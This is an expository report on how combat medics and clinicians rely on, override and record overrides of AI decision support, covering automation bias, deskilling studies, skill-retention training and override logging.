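Even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after bad advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a similar difference in radiography, where wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students.

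Experience may also make people reject good advice. According to Medical Economics, algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. A veteran medic could therefore have both a higher r and a higher f than a new one, and the difference in f could matter more if the software is accurate.

There is less evidence about rank. A surgical resident in the trauma study by Mastrianni and colleagues said a junior doctor might be more afraid to contradict the AI because they would assume it had learned from the best standard. A medic might feel more pressure to follow the tablet's advice if a remote physician had endorsed it, since rejecting it would also mean contradicting a doctor.

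An organisation can reduce that pressure. TechTarget reports that UMass Memorial Health, a hospital system in Massachusetts, promised nurses they would not get into trouble for overriding its AI triage tool. In the first few weeks, a nurse disagreed with the tool about how ill a patient was, and the patient had a seizure about 20 minutes later. The nurse concluded the tool had been right, and a hospital leader said staff were afterwards "definitely sold". One memorable case is weak evidence of a tool's accuracy, so nurses could now trust it too much.

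### Judging before seeing the advice

One proposed remedy is to have the medic commit to an answer before the tablet shows its own. This preserves an independent judgement and makes disagreements visible. Chanda's physicians worked in this order, yet they abandoned their own right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it doesn't show whether the order helped. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial that tried both orders. In either order, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but doctors using AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

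Committing first could also make a medic reluctant to change a wrong answer, which would raise f. Committing first takes time too. Chanda's team expected 16 questions to take 20 to 30 minutes, or 75 to 113 seconds each, including time to judge the sources. At that rate, four casualties would take five to seven and a half minutes. A medic could instead tap "urgent" or "not urgent" for each casualty before the ranking appears, which might take five seconds per person and would match how medics already sort casualties. Nobody has tested whether such a brief judgement gives any protection.

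The method doesn't suit a pump that adjusts its flow every minute, but a medic could still estimate the casualty's condition from the pulse and skin before looking at the pump's screen.

### Prompts to check

Prompts work best when they lead people to verify the advice, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that require an explicit check before a clinician changes an answer. On a triage tablet, the prompt should name a check the medic can do quickly, such as "feel the wrist pulse", because a box labelled "I have considered this advice" would add a tap without making the medic verify anything.

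The time spent on checks depends on when the prompt appears. Suppose each check takes 20 seconds, and start from a = 0.9, r = 0.5 and f = 0.10. Checking every recommendation would take 33 minutes per 100 decisions. If this raised r to 0.7, it would prevent two wrong decisions, or one for about every 17 minutes of checking.

A prompt that appears only when the medic is about to override would take much less time. At the same starting values, the medic overrides 14 of every 100 recommendations, five rightly and nine wrongly. Checking those 14 would take less than five minutes. If the prompt halved f to 0.05, it would prevent 4.5 wrong decisions, with about one minute of checking for each.

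These effects are assumptions, and a prompt before an override could discourage medics from correcting real errors. It would not help a medic who accepts wrong advice without thinking. It would also be dangerous on the pump's stop control, where a 20-second check could let a harmful treatment continue. The tablet could reserve prompts for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as using the last unit of blood, and require a check both when the medic accepts the advice and when the medic rejects it.

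### Training on known failures

The doctors in the Pakistan trial followed wrong advice even after 20 hours of general training in AI, which shows that such training is not enough. A combat medic's course lasts just over 16 weeks, and 20 hours would take up about half a working week of it.

A short warning takes much less time, since medics can read it in seconds. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, researchers asked 175 university students to imagine that they were clinicians and classify tissue samples for an invented disease. They told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told another that it was right 80% of the time, and gave a third no figure. The researchers concluded that warning people about possible errors reduces the bias they pick up from an AI. But medics may forget the warning by the time they are treating casualties, and they can't work out from an average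 error rate which advice to doubt.

Training on specific failures could fill that gap. An instructor might show medics that the tablet ranks a casualty too low when a cold hand spoils the reading, then have them find that error in a mixed set of good and bad recommendations. The set must include enough good ones, because a medic who practises only on failures could learn to reject everything. Twelve two-minute cases, with a minute of feedback after each, would take 36 minutes. A trial could compare this with general AI training of the same length and measure r and f in medics who are tired and have several casualties to treat.

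## Keeping medics able to triage and treat without the machine

Training medics to recognise the tablet's typical errors assumes that they can judge a casualty without it. Some medics may have lost that ability because a machine has been doing the work (deskilling). Others may never have acquired it, because they have used the tablet since their first course. A medic can also learn a wrong rule from a machine. After watching a pump give more blood every time blood pressure dropped, they may assume that low pressure always means bleeding and stop checking for trapped air.

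Each problem needs different training. A short refresher may restore a lost skill, but a medic who never had it needs the full course. If a medic has learned a wrong rule, practice on ordinary cases would reinforce it, so an instructor has to choose cases in which the rule fails.

Override authority does little good if the medic can't tell when to use it. In the earlier example, a slipping cuff cut the tablet's accuracy to 50%, and the medic's overrides added 20 percentage points. If the medic's judgement fades until they correct only 20% of the errors and wrongly override 30% of the right answers, their overrides change accuracy by 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.05, a loss of 5 percentage points. Casualties would then do better if the medic never overrode the tablet.

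### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The strongest clinical evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for spotting growths in late 2021. A trial switched the software on or off according to the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

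The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations before the software was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Other changes could explain some or all of the drop. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Their examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest drops, as would happen if those rates were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

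The results with the software also raise doubts. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, fewer than before it was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or a change in patients would lower detection both with and without the software. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that deskilling may have lowered unaided detection in earlier randomised trials too, which would have made AI look more useful than it was.

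In a published reply with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and pay more attention to other tasks. They consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills needed when the tool is missing or wrong. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping, and argue that the doctors were waiting for the AI's markings instead of searching. The Polish team replied that its study was meant to generate hypotheses and that rigorous trials should come next.

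### Newer studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
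| 7 with 100–1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was gone, but the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. The less experienced doctors also had well over a year of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

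The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen's team suggests any deskilling may therefore be temporary. Medics are closer to the Polish doctors, because their tablet would work on most days and then fail without warning.

A longer Japanese study of that situation, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), took place at a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. However, this was a single centre, and three years of experience could again have hidden some loss of skill. On balance, the colonoscopy studies make deskilling plausible but don't establish it.

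There is even less evidence on whether people who learn with AI acquire the skill themselves. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials and found that trainees detected more adenomas while using AI. It identifies their unaided performance after training as the priority for future research. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later got better results when working independently, but the study included only six doctors.

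### What pilots lose

Aviation has a longer history of automation. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, who asked airline pilots to fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, who land far more often. The difference may reflect a general lack of practice, of which automation is only one cause.

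In a 2014 experiment by Stephen Casner and colleagues, sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, but they had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of their position without a map display. If medics are similar, they may still be able to pack a wound after years with a tablet but find it harder to decide which casualty to treat first.

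### What medics can do unaided

Civilian crews triage about four in five simulated casualties correctly. *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time* reports 83.6% accuracy for 1,090 casualties in full-scale exercises, and *The Ten Second Triage Tool* reports about 80% for two triage schemes used by ambulance, police and fire crews. There appears to be no comparable figure for combat medics.

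Triage skill fades within about a year. In *Primary mass casualty incident triage* (2018), Dittmar, Wolf and colleagues gave German ambulance staff and volunteers four hours of training and tested them on dummies. Professional paramedics chose the right category 84% of the time at first and 71% about 15 months later, although they had the written algorithm with them. Among all participants, the share of decisions that put someone needing immediate treatment in a lower category rose from 6% to 13%. After a 45-minute lecture, the paramedics' accuracy was 88%. The groups were small, and some people missed a session.

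Skill in rarely used procedures can fade faster. In *Retention of En Route Cricothyroidotomy Skills in Novice Providers*, Kraemer, Lopreiato and colleagues (2024) trained 89 novices to cut an airway through the front of the neck in a simulated evacuation helicopter. To pass, they had to finish within 40 seconds and complete at least nine of ten steps. Only 7 of the 22 retested at six months passed, and only 2 of the 14 retested at a year. Six of ten others passed a test at two years, having had a refresher some months before it.

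Even basic skills can be poor by the time a medic is due for recertification. *Assessing Baseline Proficiency of National Guard Combat Medics Due for Recertification* (Nichols and Noury, 2023) reports that nine medics had success rates of 44% for applying a tourniquet and 22% for packing a wound. There were no earlier scores for comparison, so some of these medics may never have mastered the skills.

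Medics get little practice on severe casualties in peacetime. Army flight paramedics surveyed for Uniformed Services University's *Life-Saving Skills at Risk* (2026) said that infrequent clinical work made them less confident in demanding procedures, and that routine unit duties took up training time. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Efforts to Assign Medical Personnel to Locations* (2025) reports that 21 of 35 military doctors and nurses interviewed also had difficulty maintaining their wartime skills. *Defense Health Care* (2021), by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the Army did not consistently track skills training for enlisted medical staff, and that no service had set targets for completing it.

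No published study appears to have measured deskilling in medics who use AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence on medics shows that their skills fade without practice, whether or not they use a machine. A tablet could make this worse by reducing the practice they get from the few casualties they see.

### Five ways to preserve the skill

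Both letters about the Polish study recommend scheduled practice without AI, but neither cites a trial of it. In the study, doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, and their unaided detection still fell. If that fall was deskilling, regular work without AI was not enough to prevent it. Feedback might help, since doctors don't usually find out about adenomas they missed. A medic could sort 20 casualty cards without the tablet and then compare the answers with an instructor's. Dittmar's participants initially took 35 seconds per casualty. At that pace, the sorting would take about 12 minutes, plus time for feedback.

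In failure drills, medics practise noticing a fault and taking over, as well as the treatment itself. The drills' effect on keeping up medics' skills has not been tested, though Kraemer's refresher result suggests that repeating a procedure helps. A drill that simulates a ten-minute loss of power and radio contact in a mock-up might take an hour, including preparation and discussion. As with training on the tablet's errors, the instructor should include some runs in which nothing fails.

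The quickest option is to have the medic triage before seeing the tablet's advice. This adds perhaps five seconds per casualty, but no study has shown that it prevents deskilling. A medic who always compares their answer with the tablet's may also learn to repeat its mistakes. In training, medics should instead compare their answers with an expert's or with the casualty's outcome.

Hospital and ambulance rotations let medics practise on real patients but take weeks. HMP Global Learning Network quotes a researcher who compared helicopter units in Afghanistan and found that severely injured patients had a 66% lower chance of dying with a unit of civilian paramedics than with the units that served before and after it. These paramedics were more highly qualified than the usual flight medics, so regular practice may explain only part of the difference. The choice of hospital also matters. The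 DoD Inspector General found that the Army and Navy often assigned staff to places with few chances to practise wartime skills.

A minimum unaided standard would show which medics need more training. Until recently nobody had defined proficient performance for many of the relevant skills, according to the Mayo Clinic's *SD3 Education Research Study*. Bhavesh Patel, in *Military-Civilian Partnership to Advance Standards of Performance*, presents pass marks for 21 skills from 1,457 simulated assessments:

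| Skill | Pass mark | Novices' average |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a tourniquet | 83% | 83% |
| Transfusing whole blood | 87% | 66% |
| Managing a ventilator | 77% | 55% |
| Adjusting drugs that raise blood pressure | 82% | 71% |
| Cutting an emergency airway | 90% | 34% |

The simulations assumed the resources of a forward surgical team, so the marks may need adjusting for a lone medic. The test on blood pressure drugs took just under 40 minutes per person, including instruction. National Guard recertification courses have time for such tests in principle, since they last from ten days (Longstreet, 2026, *Louisiana Guard Combat Medics Complete Recertification Training*) to the two weeks that Crane describes in Kentucky. But an annual course alone leaves too long a gap for skills that fade within six months.

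### Which skills can lapse

Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI to calculators and autopilots, which have taken over tasks that people once practised. The argument is somewhat persuasive for medics because their training time is limited, and learning to fine-tune a ventilator leaves less of it for emergency airways.

The comparison is weaker in combat, where failures and casualties tend to come together. Heavy fighting brings more wounded, more jamming and fewer chances to recharge batteries, so a device may be least available when a medic needs it most. Whether a skill can lapse depends on which failure would call for it and whether the medic would have time to look up the answer:

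| Skill | When the medic needs it | Time available | Can it lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing a breathing bag | The ventilator loses power | Under 2 minutes | No |
| Finding and releasing trapped air | Even when the pump works, because it cannot detect the air | Minutes | No |
| Sorting casualties as urgent or not | The tablet fails or omits someone | Seconds each | No |
| Giving blood by hand, guided by the pulse | The pump or cuff fails | Minutes in heavy bleeding | No |
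| Calculating a norepinephrine dilution | The pump and its spare both fail | 1–2 minutes | Yes, with a filled spare syringe and a printed table |
| Fine-tuning a ventilator | Automatic control fails but the ventilator still runs | Usually longer | Mostly, with a card of safe settings |
| Recalculating fluid flow every minute | The controller fails | Minutes | Yes, because small doses and pulse checks can replace it |

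Medics can therefore let their skill at fine adjustments lapse, as long as they can keep a casualty alive by simpler means. They still need to practice diagnosis, because they rely on it both to supervise a working device and to take over when it fails.

### A year's training for the medic in the vehicle

Nobody has tested the proposed schedule below as a whole. Its six-month interval follows Kraemer's recommendation for surgical airways. It also fits the finding in the review *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* that emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline four to six months after training.

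| How often | Activity | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Sort 20 casualty cards without the tablet, then discuss the errors (30 minutes) | 6 |
| Every 3 months | Treat four simulated casualties in a mock-up vehicle, with or without an unannounced failure (1 hour) | 4 |
| Every 6 months | Practise tourniquets, wound packing, chest needles, surgical airways and giving blood by hand (3 hours) | 6 |
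| Yearly | Take four unaided skills tests, then a 45-minute triage refresher | about 3 |
| Yearly | Spend two weeks in a busy emergency department or ambulance service | 80 |

Without the rotation, this comes to about 19 hours a year, less than a quarter of a ten-day course with eight-hour days. The tests come before the refresher so that they measure what the medic has retained from earlier training.

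A medic who fails a test should retrain and repeat it before deploying. Taking away the tablet or pump as a penalty could leave casualties with neither a capable medic nor a working device. Medics may also be unable to meet some pass marks at first. In Patel's test on blood pressure drugs, emergency medical technicians and paramedics scored a median of 71% on the critical steps, below the 82% pass mark. The preloaded spare pump is more important until medics can meet that standard.

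## Recording overrides and learning from them

Instructors need a record of when medics overrode the pump and what happened next so they can train medics on its real mistakes. Developers need the same record to find faults, and the next medical team needs it to continue treatment. A surgeon mainly wants to know how much blood the casualty received, but a developer also wants to know what the pump was doing when the medic stepped in.

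### What one entry should hold

FDA's guidance recommends that a closed-loop device log its variables and settings, every mode change (including changes to a fallback mode), the number of adjustments and clinician interventions, and every input to the user interface. It also recommends logging anything else investigators would need to find the cause of a failure or injury. For linked devices used on one patient, FDA recommends a separate standard on forensic logging, ANSI/AAMI 2700-2-1.

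This list covers what the device did and which buttons someone pressed, but not why they pressed them. A useful entry also includes the medic's reason, the confidence the device displayed and what happened to the casualty afterwards. The sample below is for the earlier case in which the medic held the pump at 10 mL per minute and treated the chest casualty for trapped air. The times and heart rate are invented.

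| Item | Entry | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 14:30: mean pressure 50 mmHg, down from 65 at 14:24; heart rate 130 | Monitor |
| Advice or action | Target 65 mmHg; flow raised to 70 mL/min | Pump |
| Stated confidence | Pressure signal good; cause of the fall unknown | Pump |
| Mode | Automatic until 14:30, then manual flow | Pump |
| Who intervened | Medic, at the pump's own controls | Pump |
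| Change | Flow cut from 70 to 10 mL/min | Pump |
| Reason | "Suspected trapped air", entered at 14:45 | Medic |
| What followed | Needle in right chest at 14:39 | Medic |
| | Pressure 65 and automatic control resumed at 14:40; 100 mL given since 14:30 | Monitor and pump |

The pump cannot detect treatment with the needle. If the medic forgets to record it, the casualty will appear to have recovered on very little blood and no other treatment, and a developer could draw the wrong conclusion. The monitor and pump clocks also need to be synchronized, or the medic may seem to have cut the flow before the pressure fell.

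### The card, the tablet and the device log

The US military's paper record is DD Form 1380, the casualty card. According to *Demonstrating Tactical Combat Casualty Care in Simulated Environments* (Little, Rivera-Nichols and colleagues, 2025), a medic is supposed to fill it in near the point of injury and attach it to the casualty's uniform, and staff at the final hospital are supposed to copy it into the electronic record. The card has space for injuries, vital signs, treatments and notes, but no field for a machine's advice. A medic could write "pump held at 10, air suspected" in the notes, but could not record the flow minute by minute.

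BATDOK is software from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) that replaces the card with touch buttons on a mobile device. According to AFRL's *BATDOK*, the software can receive vital signs wirelessly from sensors and works without a network. The Defense Department's programme for field medical records selected it in 2022. Combat & Casualty Care's *Advancing Autonomy in Forward Trauma Care* (2026) reports that full deployment of the programme's new tools was due to begin in 2026.

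NextGen Defense reports that the Air Force and BAE Systems are adding AI decision support to BATDOK. Software that both advises and records could store each recommendation next to the medic's response without extra typing, but it would have no entry for a casualty it never detected.

Device logs are the third source. Johnson says PACC-MAN's log includes automatic actions but does not mention the provider's overrides. If the log omits overrides, a reviewer would have to infer them from gaps in the automatic actions.

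Electronic records can time events much more accurately than paper ones. *Discrepancies between Retrospective Review of “Real-Time” Electronic Health Record Documentation* describes simulated cardiac arrests in which tablet entries differed from the video by 3 seconds and paper entries by 77 seconds. At 70 mL of blood per minute, a 77-second error in the recorded time of an override would misstate whether about 90 mL came before or after it. The advantage was less clear in a small study of real cardiac arrests, where an app was no more accurate than paper about when chest compressions began.

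### How much medics manage to record

Most battlefield casualties have reached hospital without a usable record. The first two figures below come from Little and colleagues, and the others come from *From Paper to Digital Medical Documentation in the Field* (Hadar, Shimon and colleagues, 2026).

| Casualties | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US, Iraq and Afghanistan, about 30,000 | Any record of care before hospital | 10% |
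| The same casualties | A record good enough to guide the next team | 1% or less |
| US, Afghanistan, 2013–14, 363 | Completed casualty card | 7% |
| Israel, Gaza, 2014, 704 | Any record of care before hospital | 12% |
| Israel, Gaza, October 2023 to June 2024, 2,984 | Digital casualty card | 39% |

The estimates vary with the sample. Other studies that Hadar and colleagues cite found some record for 18–25% of US casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. Gaps in the record could have serious consequences. In several Israeli cases, medics gave a drug more than once because of poor records and communication.

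Israel's digital system is deliberately simple. Medics enter data on a tablet with its communications disabled and save them to a chip in a plastic tag around the casualty's neck. An earlier version passed data between tablets by QR code, which was too slow in combat. The 39% probably understates what the system can do, because many units received tablets only partway through the period and the registry did not yet include every record. Still, medics have to enter vital signs by hand.

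A digital form does not guarantee a fuller record. In *Implementation of major trauma app*, staff recorded 69.5% of 37 key items with an app and 65.1% on paper, a difference that could be due to chance.

Part of the problem is that documentation takes time. Little and colleagues give a sample timeline for one simulated casualty, in which documentation took 354 of 1,303 seconds, or 27% of the scenario. Some of it overlapped with treatment, but a medic with four casualties could not spend six minutes documenting each one.

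The Army therefore wants sensors to complete the card. Little's team records simulated care with cameras, microphones and wrist sensors, and two reviewers mark when each task starts and stops to train software to recognise it. If their times overlap by less than 80%, they discuss the task and mark it again. Such a system could record the needle that the pump cannot detect, but the medic would still have to give the reason for using it.

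### Lessons from overridden drug alerts

Hospitals have far more experience with recording overrides. Their prescribing software warns of problems such as allergies and drug interactions, and the prescriber can usually override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. Reviewers judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. In the five studies that looked for harm, inappropriate overrides were associated with more adverse drug events.

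Many overrides reflect poor alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose warnings physicians often overrode, and found that only 7.3% were clinically relevant. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit after enough false alarms. Clinicians may then miss the alerts that matter.

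The largest of these datasets comes from two Saudi hospitals. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.4 million alerts in 31 months, of which physicians overrode 95.2%. For inpatients, the software produced more than three alerts per order. Pharmacists judged 79% of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate, but that rate can't be applied to the hospitals as a whole because warnings about duplicate drugs made up 80% of all alerts and only 12% of the sample.

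The software required physicians to choose a reason from a menu, but the stated reasons were mostly useless. Physicians chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override", which only repeats that an override took place, for 43.3%. Of 13,461 typed explanations, 68% were meaningless strings such as "Gjgfh".

Even a clear reason for an override may describe an action the clinician never took. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) checked 496 overrides by the 62 primary care clinicians who overrode drug-interaction alerts most often. They judged 68% appropriate. In 121 of those, the clinician had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but only 43 (36%) did so.

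### Before, afterwards or from the log

Requiring a reason first can change the decision itself, which is useful only when the clinician is probably wrong. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes a pilot in which clinicians who prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic had to type a justification that colleagues could see. If they left it blank, the patient's record stated that they had given none. The pilot found no significant effect, but *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports that a larger trial using the same methods cut inappropriate prescribing by 7 percentage points.

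Requiring a reason before an override also takes time. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes an alert that was very hard to override and delayed urgent treatment for four patients. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial of blood pressure advice for people with kidney disease, in which clinicians had to respond to an alert before they could continue. They overrode 59.6% of these alerts and postponed another 14.6%, which they could do without giving a reason. One wrote, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (a BPA is this type of alert). In four cases, clinicians appear to have ordered a drug through the alert by mistake.

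Asking the medic afterwards avoids the delay, but a tired medic may forget the reason or give one that fits the outcome. Inferring the reason from the log takes none of the medic's time, but different reasons can produce the same log entry. A medic might cut the flow to 10 mL per minute because of trapped air, because of a bad reading or to save blood. The log can also mislabel a response. In the trial by Samal and colleagues, clinicians who saw the alerts took the recommended action more often than those who did not (49.9% compared with 34.6%), even though they overrode most of the alerts. Many had apparently followed the advice later, outside the alert.

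For the pump, a sensible combination, which nobody has tested with medics, would let the medic act at once, log the change automatically, and ask for a one-tap reason when the casualty is stable or at handover. The choices might be "bad reading", "cause the pump can't treat", "saving supplies", "physician's order" and "other". If the medic does not answer, the entry should read "not given", because a forced answer could be as uninformative as those in the Saudi hospitals.

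### Why override data can mislead

The first difficulty is that the record of an override doesn't show what would have happened if the medic had followed the recommendation. Suppose the tablet recommends blood for a man who lost a foot, the medic refuses, and the man survives. The medic may have been right, or the man may have survived despite the medic's mistake. If developers label every such case "blood not needed" and retrain the tablet on them, it could stop recommending blood for people who need it.

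Comparing overridden cases with accepted ones doesn't solve this, because clinicians choose which advice to override. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts about common painkillers for people whose genes slow the drugs' breakdown. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had already taken such a drug and 4% for the others (calculated by subtraction from the published totals). Patients whose alerts were overridden might then have fewer side effects because most had tolerated the drug before.

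The same could happen in triage. Suppose the tablet recommends blood for 100 casualties, and medics refuse it for the 20 with the strongest pulses. If one of those 20 dies (5%) and 16 of the other 80 die (20%), overriding looks four times as safe, perhaps only because those 20 were less badly hurt.

Fear of blame can distort override data. Hadar and colleagues value their digital card partly because it supports legal accountability and the assessment of caregivers' performance. A medic who expects investigators to use an override as evidence may follow doubtful advice, or bypass the pump and give blood by hand, which leaves no override in the log. How often medics would do this is unknown. Commanders could reduce the incentive by keeping safety reviews separate from discipline and by treating a medic's acceptance of a system error as seriously as a mistaken override.

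### Case review and replay

In a case review, clinicians judge whether an override was reasonable given what the medic knew at the time. They should first see the case without its outcome, because a death makes a sound decision look worse. Two reviewers should judge independently. Agreement between reviewers can be measured with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.71 for overrides in the Saudi pilot and 0.79 to 0.97 in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. Reviewers who agree can still be wrong, especially if the record omits what the medic heard through a stethoscope.

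Reviewers also need to examine advice that medics accepted. Suppose two medics each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong:

| | First medic | Second medic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice overridden | 50 | 10 |
| Right advice overridden | 45 | 9 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 53% | 53% |
| Wrong advice followed | 50 | 90 |

Reviewers who looked only at overrides would rate the two medics equally, although the second let through almost twice as many errors. Reviewing a random tenth of the first medic's 905 accepted recommendations would find about five errors, which suggests about 50 in total. This estimate is rough, since the sample could by chance contain two errors or nine, but reviewers need an estimate of missed errors to work out a medic's net contribution.

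Simulated replay estimates what the rejected option would have done. In the sample entry, the controller's flow would have started at 70 mL per minute and, with the pressure still at 50, risen by 3 mL per minute each minute. Over ten minutes the pump would have given 850 mL, most of the two remaining units, instead of 100 mL. This supports the override if the cause was trapped air. If the simulation is run with bleeding as the cause, the extra blood would raise the pressure and the override would look harmful. Reviewers should replay the case with each cause and use the casualty's response to the needle to judge which was more likely.

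They can also give the recorded case to other medics in a mock-up and randomly choose who sees the machine's advice. Because every medic faces the same casualty, differences between patients don't distort the comparison. Another option is to run the tablet without showing its advice, as Samal's team did with alerts for the comparison group, and have reviewers later compare that advice with the medics' decisions. This shows how often medics would disagree with the tablet, but not how they respond to advice they see.

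### Reading a high or low rate

An individual medic's override rate is usually based on too few cases to mean much. If the average rate is 10%, a medic with average habits has about a 26% chance of overriding at least two of ten recommendations. Hospitals have the same problem. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, 93% of the prescribers who triggered kidney-related alerts triggered 20 or fewer in three years.

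Override rates also depend on the setting. Clinicians overrode the painkiller alerts 4% of the time in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine, which may reflect different patients as much as different judgement. A software fault can also cause a high rate. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists a warning about patients' home medicines that appeared by accident when outpatient staff opened a record, so staff were right to dismiss it.

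A sudden change in the override rate is more informative than the rate itself. If the rate jumps from 10% to 40% in every unit on the day after a software update, developers should examine the update before anyone retrains the medics. If the rate rises for only one type of cuff, the cuff is the first thing to check.

A low override rate is harder to interpret. The advice may be good, or medics may be accepting it without checking it, afraid to reject it, or working around the device. An instructor can test whether medics check the advice by planting errors in it during an exercise. A supply officer can look for workarounds by comparing the amount of blood missing from the vehicle with the amount recorded in the pump's log.
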